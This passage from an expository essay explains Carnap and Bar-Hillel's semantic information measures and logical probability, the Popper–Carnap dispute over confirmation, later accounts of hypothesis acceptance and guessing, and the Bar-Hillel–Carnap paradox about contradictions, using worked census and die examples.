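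According to Paris and Vencovská's *Pure Inductive Logic*, Johnson had also derived the same continuum earlier from a few intuitively attractive principles, in a paper published in 1932, after his death. The main one is that the probability that the next individual is of a given kind should depend only on how many individuals we have observed and how many of them were of that kind.

### Laws of nature

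Scientific hypotheses often take the form "all individuals have property P". In a finite language with n individuals, such a law is the conjunction of "a has P", "b has P", and so on. If P is the only basic property, the law is true in one of 2ⁿ states, so its probability is 1/2ⁿ if all states have equal weight. There are n + 1 structures, one for each possible number of individuals with P. The state in which the law is true is the only one in its structure, so m* gives the law a probability of 1/(n + 1).

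| Individuals | inf of the law under equal weights, in bits | inf of the law under m*, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.46 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 19.93 |

Under m* the law is far more probable, but both probabilities shrink to zero as n grows. In a universe with infinitely many individuals, the law has a probability of 0, a cont of 1 and an infinite inf, the same scores as a contradiction. Karl Popper had also argued that laws have zero probability, but he did not regard this as a defect in them.

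More generally, Carnap proved that in the infinite language, m* gives every sentence that names no individual a probability of either 0 or 1. "Everyone is a young male" entails "everyone is male" and is plainly more informative, but both have a cont of 1, so the measure can no longer distinguish between them.

Even with favorable evidence, the probability of a law stays low in a large universe. If the first s individuals all have P, m* gives the law that all n individuals have P a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 1). After a thousand positive instances in a universe of a million, that is about one in a thousand. In an infinite universe, it is zero after any finite number of instances.

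Carnap replied that people who rely on a law seldom need it to be true everywhere. An engineer who calls a law of mechanics well founded means only that it will hold for this bridge, not that it has no exception anywhere in space and time. Carnap therefore measured the reliability of a law by the probability that the next individual will conform to it, which he called its instance confirmation. After a thousand positive instances this is 1001/1002. That may be enough for building bridges, but it does not measure the law's information content. The report that the next individual has P adds about 0.001 bits to the thousand instances, while the law itself still adds infinitely many.

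### Hintikka's remedy

In the 1960s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka found a way to give laws a positive probability. He assigned weights first to constituents, then to states. A constituent specifies, for every kind of individual, whether any exist. Every general sentence is equivalent to a list of constituents joined by "or", so if each constituent has a positive weight, every law that is true in at least one of them has a positive probability. *Goal-Oriented Semantic Communication for Logical Decision Making* (Saz and Fekri, 2026) uses the same method for languages that also contain relations.

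The census language has four kinds, and at least one of them must have members, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 constituents. Suppose each gets 1/15. The following scores then hold in an infinite community:

| Law | Constituents in which it is true | cont | inf, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are no old males | 7 | 8/15 | 1.10 |
| Everyone is male | 3 | 12/15 | 2.32 |
| Everyone is a young male | 1 | 14/15 | 3.91 |

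The stronger law now has the higher score, as it should.

We still have to decide how to divide each constituent's weight among its states, and this choice determines whether instances can support a law. A language with P as its only property has three constituents: everyone has P, nobody has it, or some do and some do not. In Saz and Fekri's system, all the constituents that the evidence leaves open are equally probable. Observing one individual with P therefore raises the probability of the law "everyone has P" from 1/3 to 1/2, but further instances do not raise it any more.

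But we can also spread the weight of the mixed constituent as m* does. A long run of individuals with P is then improbable in a mixed community, so each further instance makes the law more probable. After s instances the law's probability is (s + 1)/(s + 2), or 11/12 after ten. The law carries 1.58 bits at the start, and after ten instances it adds only 0.126 bits.

Hintikka's approach therefore corrects the scores of laws, but someone must also choose how probable laws are before there is any evidence. Giving the constituents equal weights is only one option. Hintikka's "two-dimensional continuum" sets this probability with a second parameter besides λ. The higher the parameter, the more instances it takes to make a law probable. As it grows without limit, the probability of laws falls to zero, as in Carnap's system.

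### Does anyone perceive these probabilities?

Frank Ramsey objected to logical probability long before Carnap worked on it. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes held that evidence and hypothesis stand in a logical relation of probability, which we can sometimes perceive directly. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, Ramsey replied that he did not perceive any such relation and suspected that other people did not either. He argued that the relation should be easiest to see between very simple sentences, such as "this is red" and "that is red", yet nobody claims to be sure how probable one makes the other.

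Carnap's theory does not require anyone to perceive the relation, because arithmetic gives the probability once we have chosen a language and a weighting. The probability of "b is male" on the evidence "a is male" is 1/2 under equal weights and 3/5 under m*. But Ramsey's doubt still applies when we ask which value is the correct logical probability, because nobody seems to perceive that either. Carnap had partly conceded this in 1950, when he recommended m* only as better than earlier methods and expected that others might improve on it.

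### Grue

Nelson Goodman objects in the chapter *The New Riddle of Induction* that the results depend on which properties we take as basic. Something is "grue" if we examine it before a fixed future date and it is green, or if we do not examine it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. It seems these observations should support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses disagree about emeralds that we first examine after the date.

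Suppose that emeralds can only be green or blue, and that we have examined ten, all green. If "green" is the basic property, m* gives a probability of 11/12 that an emerald first examined after the date is green, and learning that it is green adds 0.126 bits. If "grue" is the basic property, m* gives a probability of 11/12 that the emerald is grue, which after the date means blue. The probability that it is green is then 1/12, and learning that it is green adds 3.585 bits. Equal weights avoid the problem, but only because under them the ten observations don't change the probability that the next emerald is green.

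Carnap answered that "green" is purely descriptive, while "grue" mixes a description with a reference to time, and that we may choose a language whose basic properties are all purely descriptive. Goodman had anticipated this kind of answer by arguing that someone brought up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, otherwise bleen", and would complain that "green" refers to time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the choice as a pragmatic one about which linguistic framework to use, and points out that every account of scientific concepts must make it. That seems fair, but it means that we cannot make the choice by inductive logic alone.

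### One person, two census forms

Scores can depend on vocabulary even without such odd words. Suppose another census records only whether each person is a boy, meaning a young male. "Boy" is now the basic property, and the condition on negations gives "a is a boy" a probability of 1/2, so the sentence has a cont of 1/2 and carries 1 bit. In the original census, "a is a young male", which means the same thing, has a probability of 1/4, a cont of 3/4, and carries 2 bits.

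Under m*, unanswered questions can also affect probabilities. After "a and b are male", the probability that c is male is 3/4 if the census has only a question about sex. It falls to 2/3 if there is also a question about age, and to 3/5 if there is a third question, for instance about handedness. "c is male" then adds 0.415, 0.585 or 0.737 bits, respectively. Each new question doubles the number of kinds, and with more kinds, it takes more evidence to move the probability under m* away from its starting value.

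In a 1952 paper, Carnap proposed a remedy for vocabularies whose properties are connected in meaning, as "male" and "father" are. We add "meaning postulates" to the language, such as "all fathers are male", and exclude every state that violates them. The probabilities still depend on the vocabulary, however. Three kinds of individual remain: fathers, other males and females. If the remaining states have equal weights, the probability of "a is male" is 2/3 instead of 1/2, because the language includes "father". Carnap's last system, published after his death, gives each property its own width parameter, which we have to choose. "Female" could then keep a probability of 1/2 although it covers only one of the three kinds.

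A more systematic response comes from pure inductive logic, a branch of mathematical logic that studies such conditions without assigning any meaning to the properties. *Predicate Exchangeability and Language Invariance in Pure Inductive Logic* (Kließ and Paris, 2013) examines the requirement that a weighting should belong to a family with one member for every vocabulary. If we add a property to the language, the new weighting must agree with the old one on every sentence we could already express. The scores for the longer census forms show that m* fails this test. Carnap's continuum passes it if we keep λ fixed instead of setting it equal to the number of kinds. With λ at 2, the probability that c is male is 3/4 on all three census forms.

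Language invariance keeps a score the same when we add words to the language, but not when we replace them. "Boy" still has a probability of 1/2 if it is a basic property, but 1/4 if we define it as "young and male".

Carnap and Bar-Hillel thought experience could give us reasons to change our vocabulary. Their example is a New Yorker who calls the weather warm above 75 °F, cold below 40 °F, and temperate in between. If the New Yorker moved to San Francisco, almost every report would be "temperate", and it would be better to change the boundaries to 60 °F and 50 °F. They call a vocabulary efficient if we can expect its reports to carry nearly as much information as those of any comparable vocabulary. Their condition on negations makes a language as efficient as possible before any evidence comes in, and they thought this made the condition look less arbitrary. But the condition has this effect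 in every language, including the one with "boy", so it gives us no reason to start with one vocabulary rather than another.

### Choosing a method

In 1952 Carnap regarded an inductive method as a tool that a dissatisfied user can replace "just as he changes a saw or an automobile". He later preferred to let theoretical considerations guide the choice of a framework and its inductive rules together. He also distinguished credence, what a particular person believes, from credibility, which depends only on the framework and the evidence. A person's credences could reasonably treat two individuals differently, and Carnap required symmetry only of credibility. This distinction answers the objection that real beliefs are not symmetrical, but it leaves the value of λ open.

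Objective Bayesians look for a rule that leaves fewer choices in assigning probabilities. In *Determining maximal entropy functions for objective Bayesian inductive logic*, Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson use probability functions of maximal entropy, which spread probability as evenly as the premisses allow. A conclusion follows inductively if it holds under every such function. Landes and colleagues also identify conditions under which this approach gives the same results as starting from a uniform weighting and then treating the premisses as evidence.

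For the census, a uniform weighting means equal weights, so the premiss "a and b are male" still leaves the probability that c is male at 1/2. Learning therefore has to come from premisses about probabilities. If the records of similar communities justify the premiss that c is male with probability 0.7, then "c is male" adds 0.515 bits. The logic no longer requires a λ, but someone has to decide which statistics justify which premisses.

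It is also difficult to extend any of these methods to a language rich enough for science. In 1963 Hilary Putnam proved a limit on any method that meets a certain computability condition, as m* does. For each such method, there is a computable hypothesis about an ordered series of individuals, and the probability of this hypothesis does not approach 1 even if every individual we examine agrees with it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) examines two demands on an inductive logic: its language should be able to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be constructive enough for us to reason with. The paper shows that meeting the first demand makes the second harder to meet, because a more expressive language needs more complex probabilities to avoid contradicting the theorems of Gödel and Tarski on the limits of formal systems.

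## Why do more specific hypotheses score higher, and does that make them better?

A hypothesis that says everything another one says, and more besides, can never have a lower score. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose h entails k. Then every state in the range of h is also in the range of k.
2. No state has a negative weight, so m(h) is no greater than m(k).
3. Therefore 1 − m(h) is no smaller than 1 − m(k), which means that cont(h) is at least cont(k).
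4. A logarithm rises with its argument, so −log m(h) is no smaller than −log m(k), and inf(h) is at least inf(k).

If h entails k but k does not entail h, then k is true and h is false in at least one state. Every state in a finite language has a positive weight, so h scores strictly higher than k. The proof requires only that the weights be positive, so it holds for equal weights, for m* and for any other positive weighting.

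In the following chain, each hypothesis entails the one above it.

| Hypothesis | States in its range | inf under equal weights, in bits | inf under m*, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is male | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| a is a young male | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| a is a young male and b is male | 8 | 3 | 2.74 |
| a and b are young males | 4 | 4 | 3.32 |
| a and b are young males and c is male | 2 | 5 | 3.91 |
| a, b and c are young males | 1 | 6 | 4.32 |

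When neither of two hypotheses entails the other, their ranking depends on the weights. "a, b and c are male" carries 3 bits under equal weights, and "a is male and b is female" carries 2. Under m*, both carry 2.32 bits, because m* makes it more probable that people are alike.

Since cont(h) is 1 minus m(h), a more informative hypothesis is always less probable before there is any evidence. With evidence, however, c(h,e) can be high even if m(h) is low. For example, "a, b and c are young males" has a cont of 0.95 under m*, but it becomes certain once we have checked that all three people are young males.

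Carnap and Bar-Hillel do not say that a higher score makes a hypothesis better. They write that whether the information in a sentence is "scientifically valuable or not, and so forth, does not concern us". But Karl Popper had argued well before 1952 that scientists should prefer improbable hypotheses.

### Popper's improbable theories

In *Logik der Forschung* (1934; published in English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, 1959), Popper held that a theory gives more information about the world the more it rules out. The observations that would contradict a theory are its potential falsifiers. A theory that has all of another theory's potential falsifiers and more is easier to test, has more content and is logically less probable. Lu (2023), in *Reviewing Evolution of Learning Functions and Semantic Information Measures*, calls Popper the earliest researcher of semantic information for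 this reason.

Popper illustrated the idea with laws about orbits. "All heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in circles" entails "all planets move in circles", which applies to fewer things. That entails "all planets move in ellipses", which is less precise, because a circle is a kind of ellipse. A law can gain content either by covering more cases or by describing each case more precisely. A planet that didn't move in a circle would refute the first two laws, but not necessarily the third.

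Popper also compared theories by how many observations it takes to refute them. Three points determine a circle, so we need at least four to show that an orbit is not a circle. Five points determine an ellipse, so we need at least six to show that an orbit is not an ellipse. Popper thought that Johannes Kepler discovered the elliptical orbits partly because he started with circles, since the circle hypothesis was easy to refute and he could learn from its clear failure.

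Popper's comparison also makes simpler theories less probable, since a curve with fewer adjustable quantities fits fewer sets of data. Like Popper, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys held that scientists try simple theories first, but they thought this was because simple theories are more probable. Popper replied that they had confused how well a theory stands up to tests with how probable it is.

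Popper thought we could say which of two theories has more content when one entails the other. But he doubted that we could put all statements on a single numerical scale without making an arbitrary choice. The two census sentences that tie under m* but not under equal weights illustrate this problem. He thought it was worse for measurable quantities such as length, because correcting how we measure length would also change the probabilities.

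There was also a dispute about who had the idea first. In a 1942 book, Carnap wrote that the more a sentence excludes, the more it asserts, and credited the idea to Wittgenstein. Popper wrote to Carnap to ask where Wittgenstein had said so. According to Popper, Carnap replied that he had misremembered and had been thinking of a passage in Popper's book. Carnap published the correction in 1950.

Popper and Carnap therefore agreed about what content is but disagreed about its role in science. Popper wanted scientists to propose theories with high content and then try hard to refute them. The chapter *Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2019) describes this as replacing probability with the severity of tests. It also objects that logics of confirmation greatly oversimplify the role of data in learning because they start from a given piece of evidence. The same evidence sentence e can report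 a risky test or an observation that nobody expected to count against the hypothesis h, and c(h,e) has the same value either way.

### Can the degree of confirmation be a probability?

Carnap called c(h,e) the "degree of confirmation", a term he had introduced as a translation of one of Popper's. In "Degree of Confirmation" (1954), Popper argued that no probability could be what that name suggested. His argument is easiest to follow with a fair die, where the evidence is that the next throw will be even.

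| Hypothesis | Probability before the evidence | Probability given the evidence | Popper's degree of confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The throw will be a six | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.35 |
| The throw will not be a six | 5/6 | 2/3 | −0.17 |

The evidence supports "six", since it doubles its probability, and counts against "not six". Yet "not six" is still twice as probable as "six". If the degree of confirmation were a probability, the evidence would confirm "not six", which it undermines, more than "six", which it supports.

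Popper gave another example with coloured counters, which also works in the census. Suppose we learn that a is either a young male or an old female. The probabilities of "a is male" and "a is young" both stay at 1/2, but the probability of "a is a young male" rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The evidence supports the conjunction without supporting either part, so it should confirm the conjunction more. Probabilities cannot be ordered this way, because a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts.

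The last column of the table comes from the measure that Popper proposed instead. It starts from how much more probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true:

E(h,e) = [c(e,h) − m(e)] / [c(e,h) + m(e)].

Popper then multiplied this by 1 + m(h) × c(h,e) to get the degree of confirmation, which lies between −1 and 1 and is zero when the evidence makes no difference to the hypothesis. A hypothesis can score at most 1 − m(h), which is its cont. So a tautology can never score above zero, and only a hypothesis with high content can have a high degree of confirmation. Popper thought better formulas might exist, but he insisted that no formula gives a degree of confirmation unless the evidence reports sincere attempts to refute the hypothesis.

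Bar-Hillel replied in 1955. According to Michalos, in *The Popper-Carnap Controversy*, Bar-Hillel argued that Carnap had made no serious error and that the problem was only "a verbal one", because Carnap used "degree of confirmation" for a certain probability and Popper used it for something else. Bar-Hillel also said that Carnap had anticipated Popper's points, and Popper granted in a footnote that Carnap's book seemed to contain a more complicated example equivalent to the one about the conjunction.

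Popper answered at once in *‘Content’ and ‘Degree of Confirmation’*, saying that Bar-Hillel had forced him to take his criticism of Carnap further. In 1956 Bar-Hillel and Popper each published another reply, and Carnap contributed two pages of remarks. Bar-Hillel now held that Carnap and Popper were each trying to make a different everyday notion exact. The logician John Kemeny had said the same in a review.

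Popper rejected this solution. In the 1959 edition of his book, he argued that Carnap's theory contradicted itself. Carnap had written that e confirms h when e raises the probability of h. He had also written that a thing without a property cannot have more of it than a thing with the property, just as something that is not warm cannot be warmer than something that is. But in the die example, the evidence confirms "six" and does not confirm "not six", yet "not six" has the higher degree of confirmation.

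### Firmness and increase in firmness

In the preface to the second edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1962), Carnap removed the contradiction by distinguishing two meanings of "confirmation". Firmness is how probable a hypothesis is on the evidence, and increase in firmness is how much the evidence raises that probability. After we learn that the throw is even, "not six" is still more probable than "six", although the evidence has lowered the probability of "not six" and raised that of "six".

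I think each side was right about something. Bar-Hillel was right that the theory of c(h,e) is consistent, as long as "confirms" and "degree of confirmation" can refer to different things. But Popper was right that Carnap's book had used one word for both. The choice between the two meanings is more than verbal, because a scientist who looks for firm hypotheses will end up with different ones from a scientist who looks for hypotheses that the evidence has made firmer.

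We can measure an increase in firmness in bits. Before the evidence, "six" carries 2.58 bits. Once we know that the throw is even, it would add only 1.58, so the evidence has already supplied 1 bit of it. For "not six" the amount rises from 0.26 to 0.58 bits, which gives −0.32. In general the measure is

inf(h) − inf(h/e) = log [c(h,e) / m(h)].

The logician Charles Hamblin proposed this formula as a degree of confirmation in a 1955 thesis. Popper liked it as a measure of how well h explains e, but not as a measure of confirmation, because of how it handles irrelevant additions.

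The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* points out that evidence a scientist already knows can still confirm a hypothesis if we start from Carnap's initial measure, in which the probability of the evidence is normally far from 1. This is an advantage over measuring the increase from the scientist's current beliefs, because evidence the scientist already knows could not then raise the hypothesis's probability.

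### Irrelevant additions

A hypothesis can become more specific without becoming more interesting. Someone investigating whether a is male could add "and b is old". Under equal weights, this raises the score from 1 bit to 2, and adding "and c is female" raises it to 3. The score rises because each addition rules out more states, even though neither has anything to do with the original question.

The additions that raise the score most are the ones that the evidence makes least probable. If we know that a and b are male, "c is female" adds 1.58 bits under m*, one bit more than "c is male". The rule "accept the hypothesis with the highest inf that the evidence allows" would therefore make us choose a complete description in which all three people are of different kinds, such as "a is a young male, b is an old male and c is a young female". Each of the four such descriptions has a probability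 of only 1/36 given the evidence. The opposite rule, "accept the most probable hypothesis", is no better, because no hypothesis is more probable than a tautology.

Hamblin's formula does not penalize irrelevant additions either. "a is a young male" entails "a is male", so under equal weights, learning that a is male raises the hypothesis's score by 1 bit. "a is a young male and c is female" also entails "a is male" and gains the same 1 bit, although the evidence has no bearing on c. Popper thought a measure of confirmation should distinguish the two hypotheses. His own formula gives 0.375 for the first and 0.344 for the second, and each further irrelevant addition lowers the value slightly more, towards 1/3.

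Lu calls Carnap and Bar-Hillel's formula impractical because it does not account for whether a hypothesis can stand the test. It is true that inf(h) has no term for evidence. But Carnap and Bar-Hillel did not offer inf(h) as a way to choose hypotheses, which weakens the criticism. Using the measure to choose a hypothesis requires a rule that also accounts for the risk of being wrong.

### Weighing content against the risk of error

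In two papers of 1960 and 1962, the philosopher Carl Hempel treated the acceptance of a hypothesis as a kind of bet in which the only stake is information. If we accept h and it is true, we gain the content that h adds to what we already know. If it is false, we lose the same amount. The expected value of accepting h is therefore

c(h,e) × cont(h/e) − (1 − c(h,e)) × cont(h/e) = cont(h/e) × (2c(h,e) − 1).

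This is positive exactly when h is more probable than not, so content, which was supposed to balance probability, has no influence on whether a hypothesis passes. If we accept every hypothesis that passes, we can contradict ourselves. Suppose again that a and b are male and we use m*. The probability that c is a young male is 1/3, as is the probability that c is an old male, and the probability is 1/6 for each of the two kinds of female. So "c is not a young male", "c is not an old male", "c is not a young female" and "c is not an old female" are each more probable than not, but they cannot all be true.

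In 1966 Hintikka and Juhani Pietarinen changed the loss. If we accept h and it is false, then its negation is true, and we have missed the information in the negation. They therefore set the gain at cont(h) and the loss at cont(not h). Since cont(h) is 1 − m(h) and cont(not h) is m(h), the expected value is

c(h,e) × (1 − m(h)) − (1 − c(h,e)) × m(h).

When we multiply this out, c(h,e) × m(h) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. These cancel, and what remains is

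c(h,e) − m(h).

This is the increase in firmness, expressed as a difference. So a person who wants information and dislikes error in the way Hintikka and Pietarinen describe should prefer the hypothesis whose probability the evidence has raised the most. Although this result comes from Carnap's own probabilities, it gives Popper part of what he wanted, because a hypothesis that was probable from the start can't become much more probable.

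The table shows some values under m* for two different pieces of evidence.

| Hypothesis | If a and b are male | If a and b are young males |
|---|---|---|
| c is male or young | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| c is male | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| c is a young male | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| c is female | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| c is a young female | −1/12 | −1/12 |

The first evidence raises the probability of "c is male" from 1/2 to 2/3, for a score of 1/6. It raises the probability of "c is a young male" from 1/4 to 1/3, for a score of only 1/12. Adding the claim that c is young halves the score because the evidence contains nothing about age. The second evidence raises the probability of "c is a young male" from 1/4 to 1/2, and the more specific hypothesis scores higher. More detail is an advantage here only if the evidence supports it.

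The rule works less well for hypotheses that the evidence counts against. "c is a young female" scores higher than "c is female", although the only difference is the unsupported claim about age. A more specific claim starts with a lower probability, so the evidence can't reduce it by as much, and an irrelevant addition moves a negative score closer to zero. A contradiction scores zero, so it ranks above both. This does no harm if we only want the best hypothesis, but it makes the scores hard to use for ranking the others.

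### Which hypotheses should compete?

So far, all the candidate hypotheses have been about c. If we consider every sentence of the language, the evidence itself always scores highest.

To see why, we can work out what each state contributes to c(h,e) − m(h) if we include it in the range of h. Let w be the weight of the state:

1. If e is true in the state, including it adds w/m(e) to the first term and takes away w through the second. Since m(e) is less than 1, the total rises.
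2. If e is false in the state, including it adds nothing to the first term and still takes away w, so the total falls.
3. The best range therefore contains every state in which e is true and no others, which makes h equivalent to e.

For the evidence "a and b are male", repeating the evidence earns the maximum score, 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, far above the 1/6 for "c is male". Repetition is the safest way to be informative, but a scientist wants to go beyond the evidence, so the rule needs a restricted set of candidates.

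Hintikka and Pietarinen were mainly interested in general hypotheses. With Hintikka's approach, the probability of the law "everyone has P" can rise from 1/3 to (s + 1)/(s + 2) after s instances, and the law's value is the size of that increase. The more cautious "someone has P" is certain after one instance, but its probability started at 2/3, so its value stays at 1/3. The two hypotheses have equal value after one instance, but the law has the higher value from the second instance on, and its value is 0.58 after ten. With Carnap's m*, the law would have a value of zero in an infinite community, however many instances we observed.

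Isaac Levi, in a 1967 book called *Gambling with Truth*, made the restriction part of the method. An investigator starts with a question and a list of its complete answers, exactly one of which is true. Only these answers, and combinations of them joined by "or", can compete. Levi also let the investigator decide how much a gain in information is worth. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, reduce his formula for the expected value of an answer to

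probability of the answer − q × (complete answers it leaves open) / (all complete answers),

where q is a degree of boldness between 0 and 1. Each complete answer that we leave open therefore costs the same amount, and it is worth keeping only if its probability is higher than its cost.

Say we know that a and b are male, and the question is which of the four kinds c belongs to. Each kind left open lowers an answer's value by q/4, where q is the person's boldness. The two female kinds have a probability of 1/6 each, so a person whose boldness is above 2/3 will rule them out and answer "c is male". A more cautious person will leave all four kinds open. At full boldness, the value of "c is male" is 2/3 − 1/2, or 1/6. This is the same as under Hintikka and Pietarinen's rule, because the four kinds were equally probable initially.

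Levi's method also stops rewarding irrelevant additions. "c is male and it is raining" leaves the same two kinds open as "c is male" but is less probable, so it is a worse answer. But the value of a hypothesis now depends on the investigator's question and degree of boldness. Such a theory belongs to pragmatics under Carnap and Bar-Hillel's division between semantics and pragmatics.

### Good guesses

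Philosophers have recently applied the same idea to ordinary guessing. Dorst and Mandelkern describe Latif, who has to choose between four law schools. Based on past applicants, the probability that he will choose Yale is 38 percent, Harvard 30 percent, Stanford 20 percent and NYU 12 percent. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses. "Not Yale" is an odd guess, although it is more probable than "Yale". "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is also odd, although at 70 percent it is slightly more probable than "Yale or Harvard".

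If people only wanted to be right, they would always guess "one of the four". *Guessing as Compression* makes the same point with the guess that some country will win the World Cup, which is almost certain to be true but useless. Dorst and Mandelkern conclude that people trade off accuracy against informativeness, defined as the share of complete answers that an answer rules out. "Yale" rules out three of the four, so it gets 3/4, and "Yale or Harvard" gets 1/2. This is the same as cont if we treat the four complete answers as the possible states and weight them equally.

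Dorst and Mandelkern think that "NYU" and "Yale" are equally informative answers to the question, because each settles it completely. Their measure of informativeness therefore does not use the actual probabilities. Inf does use them, and it would assign 3.06 bits to "NYU" and only 1.40 to "Yale".

The expected value of a guess is its probability multiplied by J raised to the power of its informativeness. J is a number, at least 1, that expresses how much the guesser cares about being informative. The best guess changes as J rises:

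| J | Best guess | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.67 | Yale, Harvard, Stanford or NYU | 1 |
| 1.67 to 2.80 | Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 |
| 2.80 to 10.25 | Yale or Harvard | 0.68 |
| Above 10.25 | Yale | 0.38 |

No value of J makes "not Yale" the best guess. "Not Yale" means "Harvard, Stanford or NYU", which rules out as many schools as "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" but is less probable. "Yale, and it's cold in London today" fails for the same reason that irrelevant additions fail in Levi's method. A false guess is worth zero, so contradictions score zero and every possible answer scores more. This improves on Levi's formula, in which "yes" to the question "Will Latif go to Yale?" scores below a contradiction when q is above 0.76.

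In experiments, people sometimes rank a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, which it can never be. Dorst and Mandelkern use the theory to suggest that these people are rating the statements as guesses, and a conjunction can be a better guess because it says more. They have also applied the idea to estimates of unknown quantities, where people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. People may be deliberately giving up some accuracy to say something useful, although the usual explanation is overconfidence. If so, people value specific statements, sometimes enough to accept a good chance of being wrong.

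Others accept the tradeoff but reject the formula. Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, argues that the formula violates some plausible constraints on good guesses, and proposes a different way to combine accuracy and specificity. Linnemann and Azhar's *Better permissible guesses* (2024) offers another account of which guesses are permissible. *Guesswork* (2026) bases a theory of accuracy on guesses. On this view, a degree of belief corresponds to the all-or-nothing guesses a person would make in answer to questions, so we can judge the accuracy of someone's beliefs without much of the mathematics of expected value.

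A harder problem is that the best guess can change with the question. For someone with a high J, the best answer to "Where will Latif go?" is "Yale". But if we ask the same person "Will Latif go to Yale?", the best answer is "no", which is 62 percent likely and rules out as much as "yes" does. Dorst and Mandelkern accept this as a feature of guessing. Teague, in *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry*, argues that rational inquiry seems to require the two guesses to agree, and that saying the context determines which question counts does not remove the conflict. The census has a similar problem, since the score of "a is a young male" depends on whether "boy" is a basic property. The vocabulary determines how finely we divide the possibilities in the census, as the question does in Latif's case.

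## Why does a contradiction carry the most information?

The sentence "a is male and a is not male" rules out all 64 states of the census community, so its logical probability is 0 and its scores are

cont = 1 − 0 = 1,

inf = −log 0 = infinite.

The logarithm of 0 is undefined, but −log m(h) grows without limit as m(h) approaches 0, so a contradiction is assigned infinite information. No consistent sentence has as high a value, not even a complete state-description.

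The result does not depend on the weights or on these two formulas. In classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence whatever, as a short argument shows:

1. Suppose that a is male and a is not male.
2. Since a is male, "a is male or b is old" is true.
3. But a is not male, so b must be old.

In classical logic, a contradiction entails every sentence. Carnap and Bar-Hillel required a sentence to carry at least as much information as any sentence it entails, so a contradiction must carry at least as much as every other sentence. If we gave contradictions a score of zero, every sentence would have to score zero. To avoid giving contradictions the highest score, we have to drop this requirement, change the logic, or leave contradictions without a score.

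Carnap and Bar-Hillel wrote that a contradiction "asserts too much; it is too informative to be true." They admitted that it might seem strange for a contradiction to carry the most information, because no ideal receiver would accept one. But they did not mean "information" to imply truth, so in their sense a false sentence is highly informative if it says a lot.

This makes sense if we build up a description one claim at a time. Each new claim rules out more states, until the description is complete and only one state remains. Adding any claim that the description does not already entail rules out that last state too, which makes the description a contradiction. Ordinary sentences also become more informative by ruling out more states, so a contradiction, which rules out all of them, carries the most information.

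The reply fits less well with Carnap and Bar-Hillel's illustration of semantic information as what an ideal receiver would get from a sentence. The illustration fails for contradictions, because a receiver who rejects a contradiction learns nothing from it about the community.

Two sentences that are each consistent can cause the same problem when they contradict each other. Suppose a receiver has accepted "a is male" and then hears "a is female". The second sentence has probability 0 given the first, so it adds infinitely many bits. Under cont it adds 1/2, which is everything the first sentence left open. People often hear things that conflict with what they believe, and they usually respond by giving up one of the two claims, but the theory has no rule for this. The infinite score is therefore a problem for anyone who wants to measure what a person learns from a correction, though it can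 be ignored when combining only consistent reports.

### Two separate complaints

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, gave the result its usual name, the Bar-Hillel-Carnap paradox, in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004), though he conceded that "paradox" was a slight exaggeration. In his example, the classic theory assigns more content to "a triangle has four sides" than to "the earth has only one moon".

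Critics often combine this with a second complaint, that false sentences get the same score as true ones of equal probability. Suppose all three inhabitants of the census community are young males. Then "a is a young male" is true and "a is an old female" is false, but under equal weights each carries 2 bits.

Floridi lists several earlier proposals that deal with contradictions but not with the second complaint. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory excludes impossible outcomes from the start. Eliezer Lozinskii gave all inconsistent cases the same infinite value, while John Mingers, and later Janet Aisbett and Greg Gibbon, gave them all a value of zero. Under any of these proposals, "a is an old female" can still carry 2 bits.

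### A logic that tolerates contradictions

Another way to treat contradictions differently is to change the logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) defines a paraconsistent logic as one in which a contradiction does not entail everything. In such a logic, the argument that b is old fails at its last step. If a can be both male and not male, then "a is male or b is old" can be true because a is male, even though a is also not male and b is young.

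Gorsky (2018), in *The Dissolution of Bar-Hillel–Carnap Paradox by Semantic Information Theory*, proposes basing the measure on a paraconsistent logic called LFI1, because contradictory information is often relevant in practice. One of Gorsky's examples is a riddle that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam posed in 1976. One player thinks of a number and the other asks questions to find it, but the first player may lie a fixed number of times. If only one lie is allowed and the same question gets both "yes" and "no", the answers contradict each other, but the questioner learns that the lie has been used.

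The scores change in a simple model where each atomic sentence is true only, false only, or both, with equal weights, and a sentence holds wherever it is at least true. "a is male" holds in two of three cases and carries 0.58 bits, while "a is male and a is not male" holds in one of the three and carries 1.58 bits. The census now has 3⁶ = 729 states, and "a, b and c are young males" holds in 64 of them, which gives it 3.51 bits. An ordinary full description therefore scores higher than a contradiction about one person's sex.

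A sentence that contradicts itself on all six questions holds in only one state, so it carries 9.51 bits, more than any other sentence in the model. Logics like LFI1 can also express that a question is free of contradiction. If we add this about a's sex to "a is male and a is not male", no state is left and the score is infinite again. The new logic lowers the scores of limited contradictions, but the sentence that asserts the most still has the highest score.

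Ulam's game and similar cases don't require a new logic either. "The player answered yes and then no" is a consistent sentence about the player, so the original theory applies to it as it does to any other sentence. Likewise, "The witness gave two incompatible accounts" is consistent, and a detective learns something from it without having to accept both accounts.

### Must information be true?

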